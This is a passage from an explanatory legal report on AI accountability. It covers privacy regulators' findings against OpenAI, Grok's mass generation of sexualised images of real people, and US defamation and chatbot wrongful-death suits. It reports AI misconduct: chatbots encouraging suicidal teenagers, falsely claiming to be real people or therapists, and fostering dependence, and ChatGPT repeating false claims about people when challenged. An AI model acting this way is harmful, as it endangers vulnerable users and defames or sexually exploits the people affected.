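In OpenAI's own tests, between 20 and 50 percent of ChatGPT's answers appeared to be wrong, depending on the model and the subject. The company objected that these tests did not measure overall accuracy or the accuracy of statements about people. It also confirmed that it had never done a general assessment of the accuracy of statements about people by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. ChatGPT falsely claimed that an academic had worked on a certain project, and repeated the claim when the investigators challenged it.

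Canada's federal privacy statute requires information to be accurate enough for its purpose, so a wedding speech can contain more errors than an assessment of a job applicant. OpenAI displayed a small grey line at the bottom of the screen stating that ChatGPT could make mistakes, but the regulators found that the company gave users too little information to judge whether an answer was accurate enough for their purpose.

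OpenAI has since published tests of how accurately its models answer questions about people. Without web search, the newer models it first tested were right between 15.5 and 70 percent of the time, averaging 41 percent. In different tests, a version of GPT-5 had error rates between 0.7 and 3.7 percent. The improvement may be real, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. The second set of tests also included biographies of notable people, and models have far more reliable text to learn from about them than about private people.

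OpenAI said that it could not delete one person's information from a trained model. Instead, it blocks the person's details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training data. It does so only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking, which is often impossible for someone with a common name. The federal commissioner ultimately accepted this substitute, given the technical obstacles and the new filter.

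### Where the four regulators differed

All four regulators found the complaint well founded, meaning OpenAI had broken the law. They disagreed over whether its later changes had solved the problem. "Conditionally resolved" in the table below means the regulator will consider the matter settled if OpenAI keeps its promises.

| Regulator | Outcome | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved | Recommendations only; the Federal Court can make orders and award damages |
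| British Columbia | Unresolved, because of consent | Binding orders; courts can fine an organisation up to C$100,000 for certain offences |
| Alberta | Unresolved, because of consent | Binding orders; courts can fine an organisation up to C$100,000 for certain offences |
| Quebec | Consent and retention unresolved; purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved | Binding orders and penalties of up to C$10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; courts can impose larger fines |

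The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, decided that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for its newer models. The filter had reduced the amount of personal information in the training data, and by 2026 the public knew more about how companies train AI. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026), Dufresne said that OpenAI's measures would address his concerns under the federal statute, and he called on Parliament to modernise it.

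The British Columbia and Alberta statutes left less room for this approach. They allow a company to assume consent mainly when people voluntarily give it their information for a particular purpose, or when it notifies them and they do not object. Neither condition was met for the people whose posts OpenAI had scraped. The two regulators concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for that data. Diane McLeod, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, said in her office's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) that the company "did not appear to turn its mind adequately to privacy compliance".

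Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI had not documented whether people knew about or agreed to the use of their information. The regulator also found that ChatGPT broke a provincial rule requiring technology services to use their most private settings by default, because it used conversations for training unless the user switched this off.

In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the law professor Teresa Scassa (2026) criticises the federal reasoning. She argues that implied consent here "moves closer to fantasy", and that Dufresne was using it as a substitute for the GDPR's legitimate-interests ground, which Canada lacks. She blames the outdated statute more than the commissioner, and sees value in a negotiated solution that probably avoided litigation. Her criticism seems right. Many people learned to expect AI training because companies had already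 done it without asking, so a test based on expectations can reward the company that moves first.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI maintained that it had complied with the law in most respects. It told the regulators that it had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and had used the filter throughout the training of its current models. In OpenAI's tests, the filter caught 98 to 99 percent of the personal details in a public set of sample texts after some training on similar examples. The regulators had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they could not check how well the filter worked on OpenAI's training data.

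The company also promised that within three months it would explain its data sources more clearly and warn people without accounts, before their first message, that it might train on their chats. Within six months, by early November 2026, it would make its data exports easier to read, confirm that it had stopped using old datasets to develop models, and test a safeguard for the children of public figures. It also agreed to send the regulators quarterly progress reports until it had met every commitment.

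The regulators had also recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, including social media and forums. OpenAI did not promise to do that, and the federal commissioner accepted the filter and the other measures instead.

### The Italian ban and fine

Italy acted much faster. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante lifted the ban subject to conditions, including that OpenAI run an information campaign in the Italian media.

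The investigation continued, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, the authority alleged that OpenAI failed to report the March 2023 breach, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, gave people inadequate information and had no system for checking users' ages. It also alleged that the company had never run the campaign, and ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

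OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. It considered only the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

### The one-stop-shop rule

Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data across several European countries normally answers to one lead regulator, in the country where it has its main base. This "one-stop shop" prevents thirty regulators from reaching conflicting decisions on the same conduct. But if a company has no European base, any national regulator can investigate how it handles local people's data.

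OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so the Garante was entitled to act. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) gives the dates that decided the case. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. The Garante formally notified the company of its allegations on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base, which made the commission the lead regulator. The Garante issued its fine almost nine months later.

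The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before 15 February, and it sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already issued a final decision. The court added that, if jurisdiction depended on whether a breach was continuing, a judge would have to examine the merits to decide which regulator had jurisdiction. Other European regulators with open cases against OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

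The court found that the exceptions for urgent measures and purely local cases did not apply. It did not decide whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training or should have reported the breach. Ireland can still pursue those allegations.

On 19 March the Garante said it could not yet decide whether to appeal because it had not seen the court's reasons. Those reasons became public on 28 May. In its account dated 17 June, ADVANT Nctm mentions no appeal. It presumes that the Irish commission will take up the allegations, but reports no step by the commission to do so.

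The ruling gives companies a reason to set up a European base before a regulator finishes its work. ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country as a "strategic lever". The court did not find that OpenAI chose Ireland to escape the Garante. The lead regulator's discretion is also limited. When other authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, the European board required a higher fine, and the final total was €225 million.

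### Whether a duty needs a working penalty

OpenAI's duties still apply even though it has no fine to pay. A regulator can enforce them in a new case, and the GDPR lets people harmed by a breach sue for compensation whether or not a regulator acts. But a company with little reason to fear punishment may not comply.

There is some evidence that privacy regulators can change how AI developers behave. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. X agreed in 2024 to stop using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot,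 Grok. Neither Meta nor X had received a fine over the training.

These examples suggest that the power to stop a company from using data can work faster than the power to fine it. The Italian ban shut OpenAI out of a national market, and X gave way after the Irish commission took it to the High Court. Canada's federal commissioner had neither power, so his case is a better test than these of whether companies obey duties that nobody can enforce. OpenAI changed its practices there too, though it disputed most of the findings. But three regulators that could issue orders were part of the same investigation, and European authorities were pressing the company on similar points, so the federal recommendations may not have been the reason.

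The main argument against relying on such duties is that they are a weak deterrent. A company deciding whether to launch a product will weigh the benefit of moving early against the likely consequences of breaking the law. By January 2024, ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada. The regulators published their findings more than two years later, after OpenAI had retired both models. The annulled Italian fine was less than 0.01% of the US$300 billion at which investors valued the company in March 2025.

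Larger fines may do little to make companies take care before a launch if they can delay paying for years. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against large US technology companies, said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it had imposed on them, PPC Land reports. That share will rise if Ireland wins the many appeals still in progress.

The British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI could not obtain valid consent for the scraped data, but they did not order it to stop using that data and declined to say whether its newer models comply. Under both provinces' statutes, people can generally sue for damages only after an order becomes final or a court convicts the company of an offence. The May findings contained recommendations but no order, so they did not give anyone that right to sue.

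## Unlawful content: sexual images made with Grok

Data protection law covers photographs of identifiable people, and legislatures have passed more specific laws against turning those photographs into sexual images. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X made such images on a huge scale with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Because xAI had bought X in 2025, one corporate group both developed the model and ran the platform where the images spread. Most laws in force at the time put duties on the user who asked for an image or the platform that displayed it, and few put duties on the developer.

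### What Grok allowed and what X changed

Grok has its own account on X. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* explains that a user could enter a prompt under any photo and get a realistically altered version. The Independent reported that X introduced a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025, and that people used it to undress others or put them in bikinis or sexual positions. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to produce nude images but complied with requests for revealing clothes. The difference matters because some of the relevant laws cover nudity and sexual acts but not swimwear.

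X at first held its users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January warning from X's Safety account that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions. It eventually imposed a worldwide block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated images of that kind where they were illegal.

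These changes had some effect on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images. Reuters found that Grok generated sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit deepfakes remained on the Grok platform.

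### How researchers estimated the scale

The two best-known estimates, 1.8 million and 3 million images, measure different things. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Grok made those posts over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

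The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, counted images of men and children too. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. An AI classifier marked 12,995 of the sampled images (65 percent) as sexualised, suggesting a total of about three million. Red Hot Cyber reports that the classifier scored 95 percent on a standard accuracy measure, and that researchers checked every image of a child by hand.

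CCDH's figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some of the three million images may show invented people, or users who wanted pictures of themselves.

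Other researchers got broadly similar results. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report, found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of 20,000 images from the last week of December. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). These findings leave little doubt about the scale, but nobody has established how many of the images broke a particular law.

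### Criminal law and the Take It Down Act

The main laws divide responsibility as follows:

| Law | Who owes the duty | What the duty is | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and British criminal law | Mainly the user | Not to make, possess or share child sexual abuse material; in Britain, not to create, request or share intimate images without consent | Police and prosecutors |
| US Take It Down Act | The person who publishes an image, and the platform | Not to publish intimate images knowingly without consent; to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Prosecutors; the FTC for platforms |
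| UK Online Safety Act | The platform | To assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and remove it quickly | Ofcom |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform, with extra duties for very large ones | To assess and reduce systemic risks | The European Commission, for those extra duties |
| EU AI Act ban, since 2 December 2026 | The company that puts the system on the market, and deployers | Not to supply systems that make such images without adequate safeguards, or use them for that purpose | National authorities, the EU's AI Office and courts |

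US federal law on child sexual abuse material covers a photo altered to make an identifiable child appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The main offences require knowledge. A user who asks for such an image knows what he is requesting, but a developer whose model produces it automatically may not know that it exists. The developer's claim not to have known becomes weaker if it has received reports and left the feature running. Platforms must report apparent abuse material once they know about it, but federal law does not require them to search for it.

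In Britain, it is a crime to possess a sexual image of a child, even an artificial one, or to share an intimate image of anyone without their consent, according to the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026). Creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone to create it, became an offence only on 6 February 2026, after most of the Grok images had appeared.

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. Under the Act, an intimate image must show nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures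 probably don't qualify.

The duty to remove images took effect on 19 May 2026, four months after the episode peaked. It applies mainly to services that host users' material, so it would cover X but probably not a chatbot that shows an image only to the person who requested it. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a platform that ignores valid requests, but the Act gives victims no right to sue. Victims must also find the images before they can request removal.

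### The British investigation

The Online Safety Act regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter each other's content. The Act covers an image that Grok posts on X because other users can see it. If the standalone Grok app generates the same image for one person without searching the internet, the Act generally does not cover it unless it is pornographic. Even then, the relevant duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone app.

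Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content properly, took proportionate measures to stop people encountering it and removed it quickly. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok from their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reported that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample had not been removed from X by 15 January.

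Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X. After X fixed the problem, Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content and narrowed the case to illegal content. It has not issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a serious breach continues, it can also ask a court to block the site.

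In this case, data protection law applies to the developer too. On 3 February, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully when they developed and deployed Grok, and whether they built in adequate safeguards.

### The European investigation and the new ban

The European Commission announced its own case on 26 January, in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X has enough European users to count as a "very large online platform", so it must assess and reduce what the Digital Services Act calls systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content. The Commission is investigating whether X did so before adding Grok's functions. The Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

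None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The omission of Grok looks like strong evidence against X, because the duty is to assess risks in advance and the omission is visible in X's own documents. But the investigation was still pending in early December. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other breaches, including problems with advertising transparency, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

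The EU has since put a duty directly on developers. European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without explicit consent. A company may not put such a system on the market if making these images is its purpose. A general-purpose system is also banned if two conditions are met:

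- its design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification; and
- it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

This test resembles negligence, but a regulator can apply it before anyone proves an injury. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images. The AI Act does not count people acting in a purely personal capacity as deployers, so a teenager who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image would be subject to national criminal law instead. A bikini picture may again fall outside the definition.

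The EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect.

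Small sites are a problem for the older rules too. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for members of the European Parliament on 200 websites and found sexual deepfakes that depicted, or were associated with, about one in six of the women. They point out that the strongest duties in EU law apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. EU law also sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas Britain and the United States now require it within 48 hours.

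### American investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January 2026. Two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, which demands that it stop but is not a court order. California had recently widened its law on sexual deepfakes to cover people and companies that knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid or abet them. The change could make a developer liable even when a user wrote the prompt.

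Victims have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York that month, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of her, including from a childhood photo. Her lawyers argued that Grok was an unreasonably dangerous product. xAI sued her in Texas, relying on its terms of service. Vergnolle cites accusations in other US litigation that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and lacked "industry-standard guardrails". She also cites reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which a jury could treat as evidence of carelessness.

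These suits focus on how xAI designed and ran Grok. Section 230 would be a serious obstacle to a suit against X merely for hosting an image that a user uploaded.

### Section 230 and AI output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on X, the victim can sue the user but generally not X. The protection does not apply to federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. It also does not cover content that the service helped create, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content.

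Courts often ask whether the service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing website required users to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, then used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but that it kept its immunity for a comments box where users could write whatever they liked.

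Developers can compare a prompt to that comments box. The user chooses the photo and asks for the bikini, and the model carries out the instruction as it would any other. A text model also draws on material that other people wrote, and courts have protected search engines that show extracts from websites. Supporters of immunity argue that if every false or offensive answer could lead to a lawsuit, developers might block lawful discussion of sex, crime or named people, and small companies might be unable to afford the legal costs.

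The opposing argument is that the model itself adds the unlawful part. In a typical Grok case, the original photo was lawful, the user supplied only a sentence, and Grok produced the sexual image. A chatbot likewise creates the content itself when it invents a criminal conviction found in none of its sources. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not protect such output, though the court decided the case without ruling on the point. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. One reason for Section 230 was that no service could check everything its users posted, and that reason is weaker for a developer that trains the model and can filter its answers.

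The case against Section 230 immunity is stronger, especially for images. Immunity makes more sense when a chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory article, because someone else wrote the harmful words. Even without immunity, a plaintiff would have to prove a tort or a statutory breach, and the developer could raise other defences, such as the free-speech arguments that companies have made in cases over users' deaths.

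### *Walters v. OpenAI* and defamation

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, lost his defamation case against OpenAI, and the court did not need to settle the Section 230 question. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely described it as a complaint accusing Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and never published it. Defamation broadly requires a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, communicated to someone else, with fault on the defendant's part and usually harm to the plaintiff.

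In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI had warned of errors in its terms. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The judge added that he had not proved negligence either, since OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. Third, Walters had suffered no loss, and he could not seek punitive damages because he had not first asked for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

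The ruling depends heavily on those facts. A private person whose employer believed a false answer and fired her would have a better case on all three grounds. The first ground would also be of little help to xAI in the Grok cases. A warning may stop readers from believing a false sentence, but a sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

Developers have fared worse in later disputes. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025, after its chatbot generated false statements linking him to the Capitol riot, so no court ruled on liability. The next month, a court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI after Grok produced a false statement that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated xAI as responsible for the statement. As in German copyright law, it could order the company to stop without finding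 that it was at fault.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI-generated search summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. It has tried to supply the evidence of loss that Walters lacked, alleging that customers cancelled contracts because of the summary.

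## Injury to users: chatbot death lawsuits and product liability

Mark Walters lost his defamation case partly because he could not show any loss. Families who sue after a death can show one, and the duty of care is broadest for physical injury. But they may have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product, that the US Constitution's free-speech clause does not protect its words, and that it contributed to a death that may have had several causes.

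Most public information about these deaths comes from complaints, which give only the family's version. The main rulings so far have decided whether a case may continue, not whether the family is right.

### The allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play celebrities, fictional people and characters that users invent. Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and their former employer, Google.

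*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months, and that he became withdrawn and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked his favourite character what it would think if he could "come home right now". The chatbot encouraged him, and he died soon afterwards.

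Garcia blamed the app's design. Its characters imitated human habits, such as hesitating and appearing to type, and many insisted that they were real people. Some claimed to be licensed therapists. The app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and until August 2024 it was rated as suitable for children 12 and over.

### Whether the app is a product and its output is speech

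On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, so strict product liability could not apply. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They have rejected claims, for example, that a violent video game was a defective product because it inspired a player to attack someone. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when an injured person alleged that its design had distracted a driver. Conway applied the same distinction and held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions inside it.

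That line is hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A character's reply to a suicidal boy is made of words, but it also results from how the company trained and configured the model. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken broadly, her reasoning would turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design, so other judges may draw the line more narrowly.

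The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives users a right to receive a chatbot's output, much as it gives players a right to play video games. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She wanted the defendants to explain how a chatbot resembles the media that courts already protect. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves content decisions to a language model.

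The free-speech group FIRE, on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis "cursory" and notes that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, because the Constitution protects listeners as well as speakers, and people can learn from text that no human wrote. But a lawsuit over how an app treats children does not have to punish any particular idea. Conway did not have to decide whether Section 230 covers chatbots, because the defendants did not base their motion on it.

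On negligence, the defendants pointed out that they had never had custody of Sewell, which Florida courts often require before holding someone responsible for another person's suicide. Conway instead based the duty of care on the allegation that the defendants, by releasing the app to the public, had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She also allowed claims for failure to warn and for deceptive trade practices, but not the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

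Eric Goldman, a law professor, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope", since a claim that survives a motion to dismiss can still fail on the evidence.

### The claims against Google and the settlement

Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia's lawyers argued that Google was still liable because it had made a component and had knowingly helped.

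A component maker is liable if its part was itself defective and caused the injury. It can also be liable if it played a substantial role in building the part into the final product and the combination was defective. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI originated at Google, and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud service and specialised chips. Conway considered these allegations sufficient. Alleging only that Character Technologies used techniques similar to those Google had already made public would not have been enough.

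The aiding and abetting claim required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. On knowledge, Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, and in 2021 the company refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also studied the dangers of such models. On assistance, Conway contrasted Google's role with Twitter's in a 2023 Supreme Court case over terrorists' use of the platform. Twitter had offered the terrorists the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly adapted its service to one customer's needs.

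The evidence that Google knew about the defects looks weak for a trial, because its research concerned its own model and Garcia would have had to prove that Google knew about defects in a later product from another company. Still, the ruling gives cloud providers and investors a reason to be careful about getting closely involved with a developer. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model and rehire the two founders.

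The case settled before a jury heard this evidence. The parties told the court about the settlement on 7 January 2026, and it dismissed the case, according to a later order on lawyers' fees (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026). The parties did not publish the terms, so outsiders do not know how much the family received or how the defendants divided the cost. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

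### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and offered to help draft a suicide note. In an amended complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had earlier weakened its instructions to the model, replacing an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to keep the conversation going.

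Seven more suits followed on 6 November. The plaintiffs' petition to have one judge manage all eight appears with the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, users allege that ChatGPT caused delusions or other psychological injury. All eight concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make people dependent. They cite its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, and its tendency to agree with users and prolong conversations.

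The suits combine several legal claims:

- Under design defect, a form of strict liability, the families argue that ChatGPT was unsafe as designed.
- Under failure to warn, they argue that OpenAI should have told users and parents about dangers such as dependence and delusion.
- Under negligence, they argue that a reasonably careful company would have tested the model more thoroughly, designed it differently or warned its users.

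Four of the suits also allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately helping or encouraging someone to commit suicide. Proof of a violation would support the negligence claim, but the plaintiffs would need evidence that any help or encouragement was deliberate.

On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco court granted the petition and brought 12 cases together as proceeding No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The order also paused all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raines, who had sued first, opposed it. Coordination saves both sides from questioning the same witnesses and arguing the same points repeatedly, but each family still has to prove its own case.

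The number of suits has grown quickly. There were about two dozen by a hearing on 24 July, when plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026), which also reported that the litigation could last for years. On 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 2026). One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark existential ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics.

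In early December it remained undecided whether ChatGPT is a product, and no jury had decided any of the coordinated cases. A related suit, over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, is proceeding separately in federal court. In April a judge refused to pause it while the state court deals with his killing of his mother, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

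### How courts test for a design defect

California has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff can win under either.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in normal or foreseeable use. A parent might say that nobody expects a homework tool to discuss suicide methods with a child. But California courts allow this test only when people know from ordinary experience how safe a product should be. OpenAI can argue that jurors do not have that kind of experience to judge how a language model should behave after hundreds of messages.

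The other test compares risks with benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. The families could propose a design in which ChatGPT ends conversations about suicide or alerts a parent. OpenAI could reply that ending a conversation abruptly may leave a desperate person alone, and that frequent alerts would stop teenagers from confiding in ChatGPT. Both sides would need experts and, ideally, tests of the alternatives.

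Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. This is harder for an outsider, who may not be able to retrain the model and show that the alternative works.

Product liability applies only if ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Earlier social media lawsuits offer some guidance. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue. A month later, a federal judge in California examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims. A chatbot is arguably closer to a product than a social network is, because the company's own system generates what the user reads.

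If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence over the same design choices, but they would lose the favourable burden of proof and have to show that OpenAI acted unreasonably.

### OpenAI's defences

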